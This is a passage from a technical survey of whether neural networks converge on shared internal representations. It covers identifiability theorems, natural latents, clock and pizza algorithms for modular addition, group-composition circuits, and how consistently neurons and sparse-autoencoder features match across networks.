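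They proved a theorem whose condition is easier to measure. The dictionary entries used for any two real inputs, taken together, must be nearly perpendicular. Entries must also vary enough in strength and sometimes occur apart, since the data can't separate two features that always occur together. If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct almost every activation well, their dictionaries nearly match, up to order and sign, and so do the entries they use for each activation. The mismatch goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

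Nelson and colleagues also proved that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs can have identical entries and reconstruct activations equally well but use different entries for the same activation, so a stable dictionary does not by itself guarantee the same representation.

Real SAEs fall well short of the ideal case. A standard SAE had a squared error of about 0.17 on activations of length 1 from the small language model Pythia-160M. The dictionaries that SAEs learn also vary between training runs.

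### Why Huh and colleagues expect convergence

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about a much wider range of networks than these theorems cover. Huh and colleagues gave three informal reasons to expect convergence:

- **Many tasks:** Each task rules out some representations. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that have to do more have fewer options.
- **Capacity:** If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express something close to it. Two small networks may each settle for a different approximation.
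- **Simplicity:** Many functions fit the same data, but training tends to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

The capacity argument depends on the other two, because a larger network also has more ways to fit the data. The argument from many tasks resembles Roeder and colleagues' theorem, in which each pair of labels adds one equation. It shares the weakness that Nielsen and colleagues found, since a network can do a task almost perfectly without satisfying that task's equation.

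Huh and colleagues also derived convergence mathematically in an idealised world. The world is a series of discrete events, and each kind of data, such as images or text, records every event in its own way. A learner sees pairs of records and has to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its score for a pair is the dot product of the two activations. With the best possible scores,

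*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two events, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For example, if dogs and leads each appear 1% of the time and appear together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 50 and the logarithm is 3.9.

If each event has exactly one image and one piece of text, these probabilities are the same for both kinds of data. An image network and a text network then give every pair of events the same dot product, up to the constant, so they arrange the events in the same way.

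The derivation is correct for its idealised world, but its assumptions are demanding. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and many sentences describe nothing that a camera could record. Frequencies also differ between images and text, because people photograph some things, such as weddings, far more often than others, such as tax returns. The derivation also requires events to co-occur in a regular enough pattern for dot products to represent the logarithms. It covers learners that compare pairs, whereas the language models behind chatbots learn to predict the next token.

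Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give a different account of what networks converge on. In their model, every input has a short list of attributes that is the same for all networks. Each network represents these attributes with its own directions and strengths, plus some noise. They proved that if the noise is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular, inputs that share many attributes are close together in every network, though the full geometry can differ between networks. This fits the measurements in which agreement on neighbours held up better than agreement on all distances. But the model assumes that networks share the attributes, so it can explain what form the agreement takes but not why networks agree.

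Researchers have proved that the training procedure itself causes convergence in one setting, deep linear networks. These networks have several layers but no ReLU, so the whole network computes only a linear map. Simon and colleagues count them among the cases where mathematics can fully describe learning. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain a proof that two such networks, with different depths, widths and training data, end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. Both networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of small adjustments based on random batches of examples.

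Most solutions with the lowest loss do not have this property, but training finds one that does. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, points out that all these solutions compute the same function and so are equally simple. Simplicity in Huh and colleagues' sense therefore cannot explain the result. The proof suggests at least six ways convergence can fail. Extending the proof to networks with ReLU or similar steps remains future work.

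### Natural latents

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis needs a result that covers people as well as networks. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them differently. A latent is an unobserved variable that an agent uses in its explanation. The aim is to find when Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

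Suppose a warehouse is either warm or cold, with equal probability. There are nine cheap sensors at each end, and each independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. Alice's latent is the temperature, and it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Once Alice knows the temperature, the readings at one end tell her nothing more about the readings at the other. This holds exactly, because the sensors' errors are independent.
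- **Redundancy:** The readings at either end are enough to work out the temperature. This holds approximately. After nine readings, the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.005 bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. With only one sensor at each end it would be 0.47 bits.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. In the exact case, Alice can calculate the temperature from either end and get the same answer. Given Bob's latent, the two ends are independent, so the two calculated temperatures are too. They can always agree only if neither varies once Bob's latent is known, so Bob's latent must determine the temperature.

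In the approximate case, the remaining uncertainty is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. For the warehouse this is less than 0.01 bits.

Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the nine readings at either end as his latent, since either set trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold for every possible Bob, Alice must be able to calculate her latent from each set alone.

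Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the bias is close to a half. The average uncertainty about one batch's majority, given the other batch, is 0.058 bits. Their theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Calculating this directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but useful.

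These theorems make part of the natural abstraction hypothesis precise, but "determines" is a weak relation because it allows any function, however complicated. The theorem applies even to the Bob who uses nine raw readings and has no concept of temperature. The two agents have equivalent concepts only if Bob's latent is natural too, in which case each latent determines the other.

The theorems also do not show that a neural network will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why it might. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how two parts of the world are related, so a system with limited capacity may favour it. It is also the largest piece of information that both parts contain, so a system with unreliable inputs may track it. These are intuitive arguments, and the proofs do not depend on any particular way of learning.

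Many things that people care about may have no natural latent. The temperature of a gas is a good candidate for a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it. But a language model's unspoken plan might affect only one sentence of its output, in which case an observer could not work it out independently from two separate parts of the text. The theorem would then not guarantee that the plan translates into the observer's concepts.

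### How far real training meets the assumptions

The identifiability theorems describe networks that have reached the lowest possible loss with unlimited data. To see how close real networks come, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M on the same data. They measured the average distance between matching activations as a percentage of the diameter of the whole representation. The distance was 22% when they aligned the runs only by reordering neurons and flipping their signs, 15% with the best rotation, and 13% with the best linear map.

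So a linear map brings the two runs fairly close together, as expected from the theorem, but leaves a gap. The gap could be noise, or it could include a rare concept that only one run learned.

ICA, which had no access to the matching pairs, closed only 25% of the difference between reordering and the best rotation. It closed nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. So without supervision, the directions are much less well determined than the space as a whole.

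These comparisons were also favourable, because both runs used the same design, data and labels. Language models from different companies usually divide text into different tokens, so their labels differ and Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not apply to them as it stands. It applies even less to a network and a person. The theorems available for that comparison are about hidden factors and natural latents, and they depend on assumptions about the world that are much harder to check than a network's predictions.

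## Experiments on small networks with known solutions

Two training runs of the same language model produce networks that match only approximately, and nobody can say how much of the difference matters, because nobody has a complete list of what a language model should learn. Small networks trained on mathematical puzzles are easier to judge because mathematicians already know ways to solve the puzzles. Researchers can also test these networks on every possible input, and can train and analyze hundreds of them.

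### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. A network that does addition modulo 59 receives two numbers from 0 to 58, so there are only 3,481 possible input pairs. For each pair, it has to pick the remainder left when the sum is divided by 59, out of 59 options.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer (the design behind most language models) that had learned addition modulo 113. The network placed the numbers evenly around circles in its activation space and added them by adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

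The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, starting with 0 at 0 degrees, they are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores coordinates, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. To add two angles *A* and *B* it therefore needs two identities from school trigonometry:

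cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

The number 1 is at the point (0.62, 0.78) on the circle. The last layer scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of this point with the answer's point. The answer 1 scores 1.00, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, and the other four score below zero.

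The clock algorithm has to multiply a number that depends on the first input by a number that depends on the second. A transformer can do this with attention, which multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer whose attention weights were constant, so it could not multiply in this way. It still learned to add, using what they named the pizza algorithm.

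The pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 3 and 5 the average is (−0.56, −0.27), which lies inside the circle, at 205.7 degrees and 0.62 from the centre. Four pairs of numbers give the answer 1 modulo 7, and their averages are as follows:

| Pair | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 205.7° | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 205.7° | 0.62 |
| 0 and 1 | 25.7° | 0.90 |
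| 2 and 6 | 25.7° | 0.22 |

All four lie on one line through the centre, two on each side. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The network has to give the same answer whichever side of the centre the average is on. Doubling the angle does this, because doubling either 25.7 or 205.7 degrees gives the same direction, 51.4 degrees.

A network can roughly double an angle using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). If the average is (*x*, *y*), the network computes |*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. For 3 and 5, these are 0.29 and 0.38, which give a point at about 53 degrees, and the nearest number on the circle is 1. Real networks use a more elaborate version of this step. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that it worked, and *Modular addition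 without black-boxes* (2024) later explained it as a way of approximating an integral.

The pizza algorithm is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. The average of 2 and 6 is so close to the centre that all the scores shrink to 22% of what the clock algorithm would give, and a little noise can change the answer. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network got 33% of sums right when they left it only one circle, and 91% with three.

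This weakness also helped them tell the two algorithms apart. In the constant-attention network, the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the two inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula for 75%.

They then trained many transformers with attention set at different levels between constant and normal. Networks with weak attention mostly learned something like the pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention learned something like the clock, and the change from one to the other was sharp. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks may have used both algorithms at once, on different circles.

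These results cover only the networks that passed a strict test for arranging their numbers in circles, which were 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and about a tenth of the deeper ones. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added. They concluded that networks do not inevitably discover the familiar algorithm. Later researchers took this as a counterexample to universality, though Zhong and colleagues had not presented it as a test of the hypothesis.

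### One family or two

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that it is not a counterexample. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives conditions under which a few small remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 after division by 7, and several leave 10 after division by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

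They argue that all the networks in the dispute do something similar. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle. Those numbers are scattered on other circles, so a few circles together leave a single answer. They proved that the number of randomly chosen circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of circles in the networks they trained grew in the same way.

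This agreement is at a high level of abstraction. McCracken and colleagues compare it to two programmers implementing the same standard search method, one with a list and the other with a queue. Even if the clock and pizza algorithms fit the same template, the networks that use them don't share the same circuits.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* makes a stronger claim, which is that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not occur in practice. The argument begins with a formula that fits most neurons in the first layer after attention. Before ReLU, such a neuron computes

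cos(*A* + *φ*) + cos(*B* + *ψ*)

where *φ* and *ψ* are shifts that the network has learned. The paper proves that if *φ* equals *ψ* in every neuron, the activations for one circle form a flat disc, just like the averages in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent of each other, the activations form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. Neither case gives the clock's single circle.

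To measure the shifts, the team recorded which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most, since a neuron with equal shifts fires most strongly when the two inputs are equal. They did this for transformers with constant attention, transformers with normal attention, and two simpler designs without attention, one that adds the two numbers' activations and one that places them side by side. They trained 703 networks across the four designs according to the main text, but 703 of each design according to the appendix.

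In both kinds of transformer, and in the design that adds activations, most neurons responded most strongly when their inputs were equal or nearly equal. In the design that places activations side by side, the inputs that produced the strongest responses varied widely. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, a statistically significant difference, while each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side design.

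The team also counted the holes in the activations of 100 networks of each design and depth to distinguish discs, which have no hole, from circles, which have one. In both kinds of transformer, the first layer's activations usually formed a disc, and those of later layers moved towards a circle. They also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and examined a group of its neurons. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in that group, and the activations formed a pizza disc.

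That is good evidence that the original description of the clock networks was wrong about the first layer, where attention could have multiplied the inputs but mostly did not.

The evidence that all four designs belong to one family is weaker. The team groups them because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the torus is just the two inputs' positions on their circles, taken together, so any layer that takes a weighted sum of those positions will produce a projection of it, whatever the rest of the network does.

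The two kinds of transformer also still differ on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input. They were 0.78 apart on this measure, and the largest distance between any two designs was 1.35. The theorem also assumes circles, so it does not explain the many networks that failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circles.

The clock and pizza algorithms seem to be two ends of a range rather than unrelated methods. Whether they count as "the same" depends on how much variation the definition allows.

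### Combining rearrangements

There is a similar dispute about the other well-studied puzzle, which is to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another is always equivalent to one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Addition modulo 7 is also a group, but a simpler one, because the order of the two inputs makes no difference.

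Chughtai and colleagues found an algorithm in which networks multiply matrices from a short list of families. They found it in networks of two designs trained on seven different groups, with four seeds for each. The clock is a special case of this algorithm, because a rotation can be written as a two-by-two matrix and multiplying two such matrices adds the angles.

Their most detailed evidence came from one network, in which two matrix families accounted for 85% of the variance in the 120 output scores. When they deleted the part of the activations that matched the matrix product for the more important family, the network did worse than random guessing. When they replaced the neurons' values with the exact entries of the product, its error fell by 70%.

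In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up but came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron gave the same value to all the rearrangements within a set called a coset, such as the set of all those that move the object in place 1 to place 2. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

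A neuron of this kind can test whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 5. That happens only if the first rearrangement moves the object to some place and the second moves it on from there to place 5. The neuron adds two numbers, which depend on that middle place:

| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
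| If the second moves an object from here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the middle places agree, the sum is zero. If the first rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to place 2, but the second moves the object in place 4 to place 5, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out the move from 1 to 5. If the two middle places are swapped, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. With a test like this for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final place, the network can identify the rearrangement.

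Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects and 100 on rearrangements of six. Removing the neurons that showed no coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. When they replaced ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for paired neurons, accuracy stayed perfect and the error fell, as the coset account predicts. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits cosets equally well, because counting the cosets that two rearrangements share gives scores that correlate with those computed from matrices.

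In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of the same neurons. The most commonly learned of the larger families can be pictured using five points spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions. Each rearrangement of the five objects has a matrix that rearranges the points in the same way. Neurons built from such a set of points show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

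This also explained why networks preferred one family of four-by-four matrices to another of the same size, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues showed that the smallest set of points has 5 members for the preferred family and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, so it needs 25 neurons for the preferred family and 100 for the other.

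Wu and colleagues also tested explanations in an unusually strict way. If a researcher understands a network, they should be able to use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is without trying every input. The team wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation, measures how far the real one departs from it, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Across 100 networks, this minimum was never above 0% with the coset explanation. With the team's own explanation, it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and calculating it took about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half the networks, the team's explanation gave no guarantee.

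A poor guarantee may mean only that the proof is too cautious, not that the explanation is wrong. But when Wu and colleagues examined the networks where their guarantee had failed, they found that many departed from the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons for some of the pairs of points. So all 100 networks had the same kinds of neurons, but many combined them in ways that nobody has fully explained.

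Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. Passing such tests therefore provides only modest support for an explanation.

### Why the members vary

Recent theory explains why networks can share a list of possible solutions but differ in which ones they learn. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer trained on every pair of inputs from a group. They proved that each neuron almost certainly ends up using a single family of matrices, or a family and its mirror image. For modular addition, each neuron settles on one circle.

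For groups like modular addition, where order makes no difference, they also proved that every family (apart from the trivial one) is equally likely. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of each family. The one with the initial advantage then grows, while the others shrink exponentially fast. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the same process as a lottery, in which a circle's chances depend on how strongly it is present and how well its angles line up between layers at the start.

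The group therefore determines the list of options, and the random starting point determines which option each neuron takes. A network with enough neurons will include nearly every option, so two wide networks would have much the same features even though no particular neuron matches. This may partly explain why larger networks often look more alike, though this is an extrapolation. The proofs use squaring in place of ReLU and assume idealised training on complete data. Real networks do not always behave this way. McCracken and colleagues found that letting a network learn its own input activations, or adding a layer, cuts the number of circles from about half the modulus to a handful, and they could not explain why.

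### Two networks that draw the same picture

The networks in the experiments described so far used related solutions, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, describes pairs of networks that produce the same output with very different internals. Each network is small and takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture.

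One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked pictures they liked and the software bred new variations from them. The other learned to draw the same picture through stochastic gradient descent. The pictures included a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

The Picbreeder networks built their pictures from well-organised parts, but the conventionally trained networks did not. Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained networks' representation "fractured" and "entangled". It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesise that large models may have the same problem.

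Kumar and colleagues tested in two ways whether the conventional networks contained a rotated version of their partners' structure, like network B in the earlier example, whose neurons each mixed colour with shape. First, they looked at the main directions of variation in the skull networks instead of single neurons. This made the conventional network look slightly less fractured, but still nothing like its partner. Second, they changed the butterfly networks' weights along random directions, a test that rotation does not affect, and the difference remained clear.

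The experiment shows that networks with identical behaviour can have different internals. The theorem about classifiers does not rule this out, because it applies only to networks that choose among many labels, and the networks in the experiment return only a colour.

The Picbreeder comparison is much weaker evidence about large models. Each network learned one picture and never had to handle a new one, so an untidy solution did not hurt its performance. Huh and colleagues expect large models to converge because they have to do many tasks at once. The two networks in each pair also came from completely different processes. Visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing pictures that varied in interesting ways, which probably favoured networks with separately adjustable parts. Most versions of the universality hypothesis concern networks that all learn by ordinary training, and a fair test of those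 versions would compare two networks conventionally trained to produce the same skull picture. Finally, a few striking pictures cannot show how common the problem is.

Even so, the hypothesis is a useful warning about how people judge networks. If researchers had looked only at the pictures, they would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

### From toy tasks to large models

Toy tasks are most useful for refuting general claims. Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks had the same design and training data but learned different features. Strong universality, which they define as the claim that all similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, is therefore false as a general law. Results from larger models cannot change that, but large models may still have more in common with each other than small ones do. Chughtai and colleagues did not test any large models.

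The positive results are harder to extend to larger networks. When different networks learn to combine rearrangements, their solutions come from a shared list that mathematicians already knew from group theory. Nobody has a comparable list for recognising dogs or predicting the next word. There may be no short one, in which case different models could learn solutions that have little in common. Researchers can only find out by examining circuits and features in larger networks directly.

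Toy tasks also leave out unfamiliar inputs, which make learned decoders hard to check. He and colleagues trained their networks on every possible input, so none was unfamiliar. Modular addition therefore has no equivalent of the dark photograph of a horse, for which two networks that have given the same answers so far might give different ones.

The difficulty of interpretation does carry over to large language models. Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had: a small network, a deterministic task, access to every input and a well-developed branch of mathematics. They still disagreed with another careful team about what the same kind of network was doing, and both accounts fit most of the evidence. Someone who reads a decoder's description of a large language model has none of these advantages, so a description that sounds right and passes a few tests deserves less confidence than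 either of those accounts.

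## Matching neurons, features and circuits between trained networks

To test whether networks trained on photographs or text have the same parts, researchers try to pair individual neurons, SAE features or circuits in one network with those in another. The share that match depends heavily on the rule for choosing pairs and the threshold for counting a pair as a match.

### Neurons

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained several networks and compared their neurons individually and in groups. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, summarise the result by saying that the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but with different basis vectors. Networks A and B in the earlier example are related in this way.

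*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight image networks trained in very different ways, including three that generate images. The team ran 1,600 generated images through the networks and calculated how strongly each neuron in a generator correlated with each neuron in the other networks, position by position across the image. Two neurons counted as a match if each was among the other's five most correlated neurons, with no minimum correlation required.

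The team typically found about 50 shared concepts, including object parts, outlines, shading and the colour red. The matched neurons also had corresponding functions. When the team adjusted the input to a generator trained on cats until its neurons matched another network's response to a photograph of a dog, the generator produced an image of a cat in the dog's pose. But each network has many thousands of neurons, so 50 concepts account for only a small part of what it contains.

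Gurnee and colleagues measured the share of universal neurons using five GPT-2 medium language models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which should be close to the best case for universality. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens of text. With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate with almost anything, so they also mixed the neurons of each layer at random and subtracted the best correlation with these mixtures. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5.

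Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron can fail this test and still have a close partner. For example, a neuron whose best correlation is 0.8 with a real neuron and 0.4 with a mixture fails because the difference is only 0.4.

Most of the universal neurons had clear roles. Some fired at a particular letter and at words beginning with it. Others fired when the previous token contained a comma, when the text was medical, or at certain positions in the text. One lowered the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Others switched attention heads off, or made the model's prediction more or less spread out. The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to a single feature.

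Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar test to five GPT-2 small models during training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The threshold affected the share more than training time did, since lowering the threshold to 0.4 doubled the final share to 11.3% and raising it to 0.6 cut the share to 2.4%.

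Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Zeroing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, reportedly changed the predictions very little. This result needs an independent check, because it would be surprising if a language model could lose so many neurons with so little effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing one should have a larger effect than removing a typical neuron.

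The most extensive comparison is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which covers language models with up to 30 billion weights and image networks with up to 5 billion. It compares models from different families, not just different seeds. Two neurons match only if each is the other's most correlated neuron. The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With a power of 0.6, this 50-fold increase would produce about 10 times as many matches, but the share of neurons that match would fall to about a fifth. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

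Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition. In their model, the features that reduce a network's errors most each have a neuron that represents almost nothing else, and these neurons match across networks. The remaining features share neurons, and each network mixes them differently. The model correctly predicted that matching neurons would respond to fewer things as networks grew, while the rest stayed mixed. Because the model assumes that the networks have the same features in the same order of importance, this correct prediction is only indirect evidence that they do.

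If individual neurons often mix several features, two networks could have identical features but mix most of them into different neurons. A low share of matching neurons would then be only weak evidence that the networks have different features.

### Pairing dictionary entries by hand

SAEs are meant to undo that mixing, so their dictionary entries might match better than neurons do. For example, suppose one SAE has four entries that a researcher has labelled "dog", "car", "wheel" and "Latin text". A second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different seed, has four unlabelled entries, P to S. The table gives the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

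| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Car | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Wheel | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Latin text | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

If each entry is matched to its nearest neighbour, "car" and "wheel" are both matched to R. One-to-one matching gives each entry a different partner and maximises the total similarity. Pairing "car" with R leaves Q for "wheel", and the four similarities add up to 2.41. Pairing "car" with Q and "wheel" with R gives 2.83, the highest total of the 24 possible pairings. Real dictionaries have far too many pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm can find the best one.

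With a threshold of 0.7, three of the four entries match, or 75%. S is the closest of the four to "Latin text", but their similarity of 0.35 is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, "car" no longer matches either, and the share falls to 50%. The average similarity of the four pairs is 0.71 with either threshold.

This method works only when both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same network. Position 12 in one network's activations has no particular relation to position 12 in another's, so researchers can't meaningfully compare directions between networks without a mapping between their activation spaces. They can instead compare which inputs activate each SAE entry, as they do for neurons.

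### How often the same entries come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared pairs of SAEs that were trained on the same activations in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Each entry in an SAE has a dictionary direction and an encoder vector, which the SAE uses to calculate how active the entry is. They matched entries between the two SAEs separately for each kind of vector, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

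Three later studies used related measures. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) averaged the similarity of the matched dictionary directions, with no threshold. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each entry, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested an SAE with only 15 entries, using one-to-one matching and a threshold of 0.7.

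| Study | Network | Dictionary entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two SAEs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% shared by two SAEs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of the other SAEs, 10% in at most 5% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% matched, on average |

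The 42% figure is a share of entries and the 0.80 figure is an average similarity, so they can't be compared directly. The two measures differ even in the hand-worked example. Song and colleagues, who presented their 0.80 as a reason for more optimism, also used a smaller dictionary and reported the settings that gave the most consistent results for each kind of SAE. Their argument that researchers should routinely measure consistency holds whichever figure is more typical.

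Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs overlapped less when they had larger dictionaries or used more entries at a time, and overlapped more when they were trained longer. Older SAEs, which use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active entries. This probably explains why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had described SAE training as robust to the seed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of a ReLU SAE's entries recurred in nearly every run, but the SAE accounted for only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the standard TopK version.

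Entries that appear in only one dictionary can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, and their similarity was 0.10. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore probably miss features that a second SAE would find.

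### When the tool is unstable

All of these comparisons involve one network at a time, so the mismatches come from the SAEs, not from differences between networks. The match rate within one network is therefore the baseline for comparing two networks. If 40% of the entries match between two networks, and 42% match between two SAEs trained on one of them, the missing 60% is no evidence that the networks differ. If 90% had matched within one network, a 40% match between networks would be much stronger evidence that they differ, although a poor method of translating between them could also explain it.

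One cause of instability is that several dictionaries can describe the same region of activation space equally well, just as positions on a map can be described using north and east or north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the entries that rarely recurred were concentrated in a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and that this subspace was similar from run to run. The SAEs seemed to have learned different directions within the same region.

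They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a given direction in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding in a small subspace is enough to produce instability, but it doesn't show that crowding causes all the instability in real SAEs.

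A mismatch between the size of the dictionary and the number of real features has a similar effect. Song and colleagues created artificial data with 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 entries. Each SAE found the real features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between SAEs was only 0.77, because the spare entries let different SAEs learn different but equally reasonable versions of each feature. When the data had 800 features and the SAEs only 80 entries, similarity fell to 0.75 with the real features and 0.60 between SAEs. Researchers don't know how many features a real language model has, so they can't choose the dictionary size that would avoid the problem.

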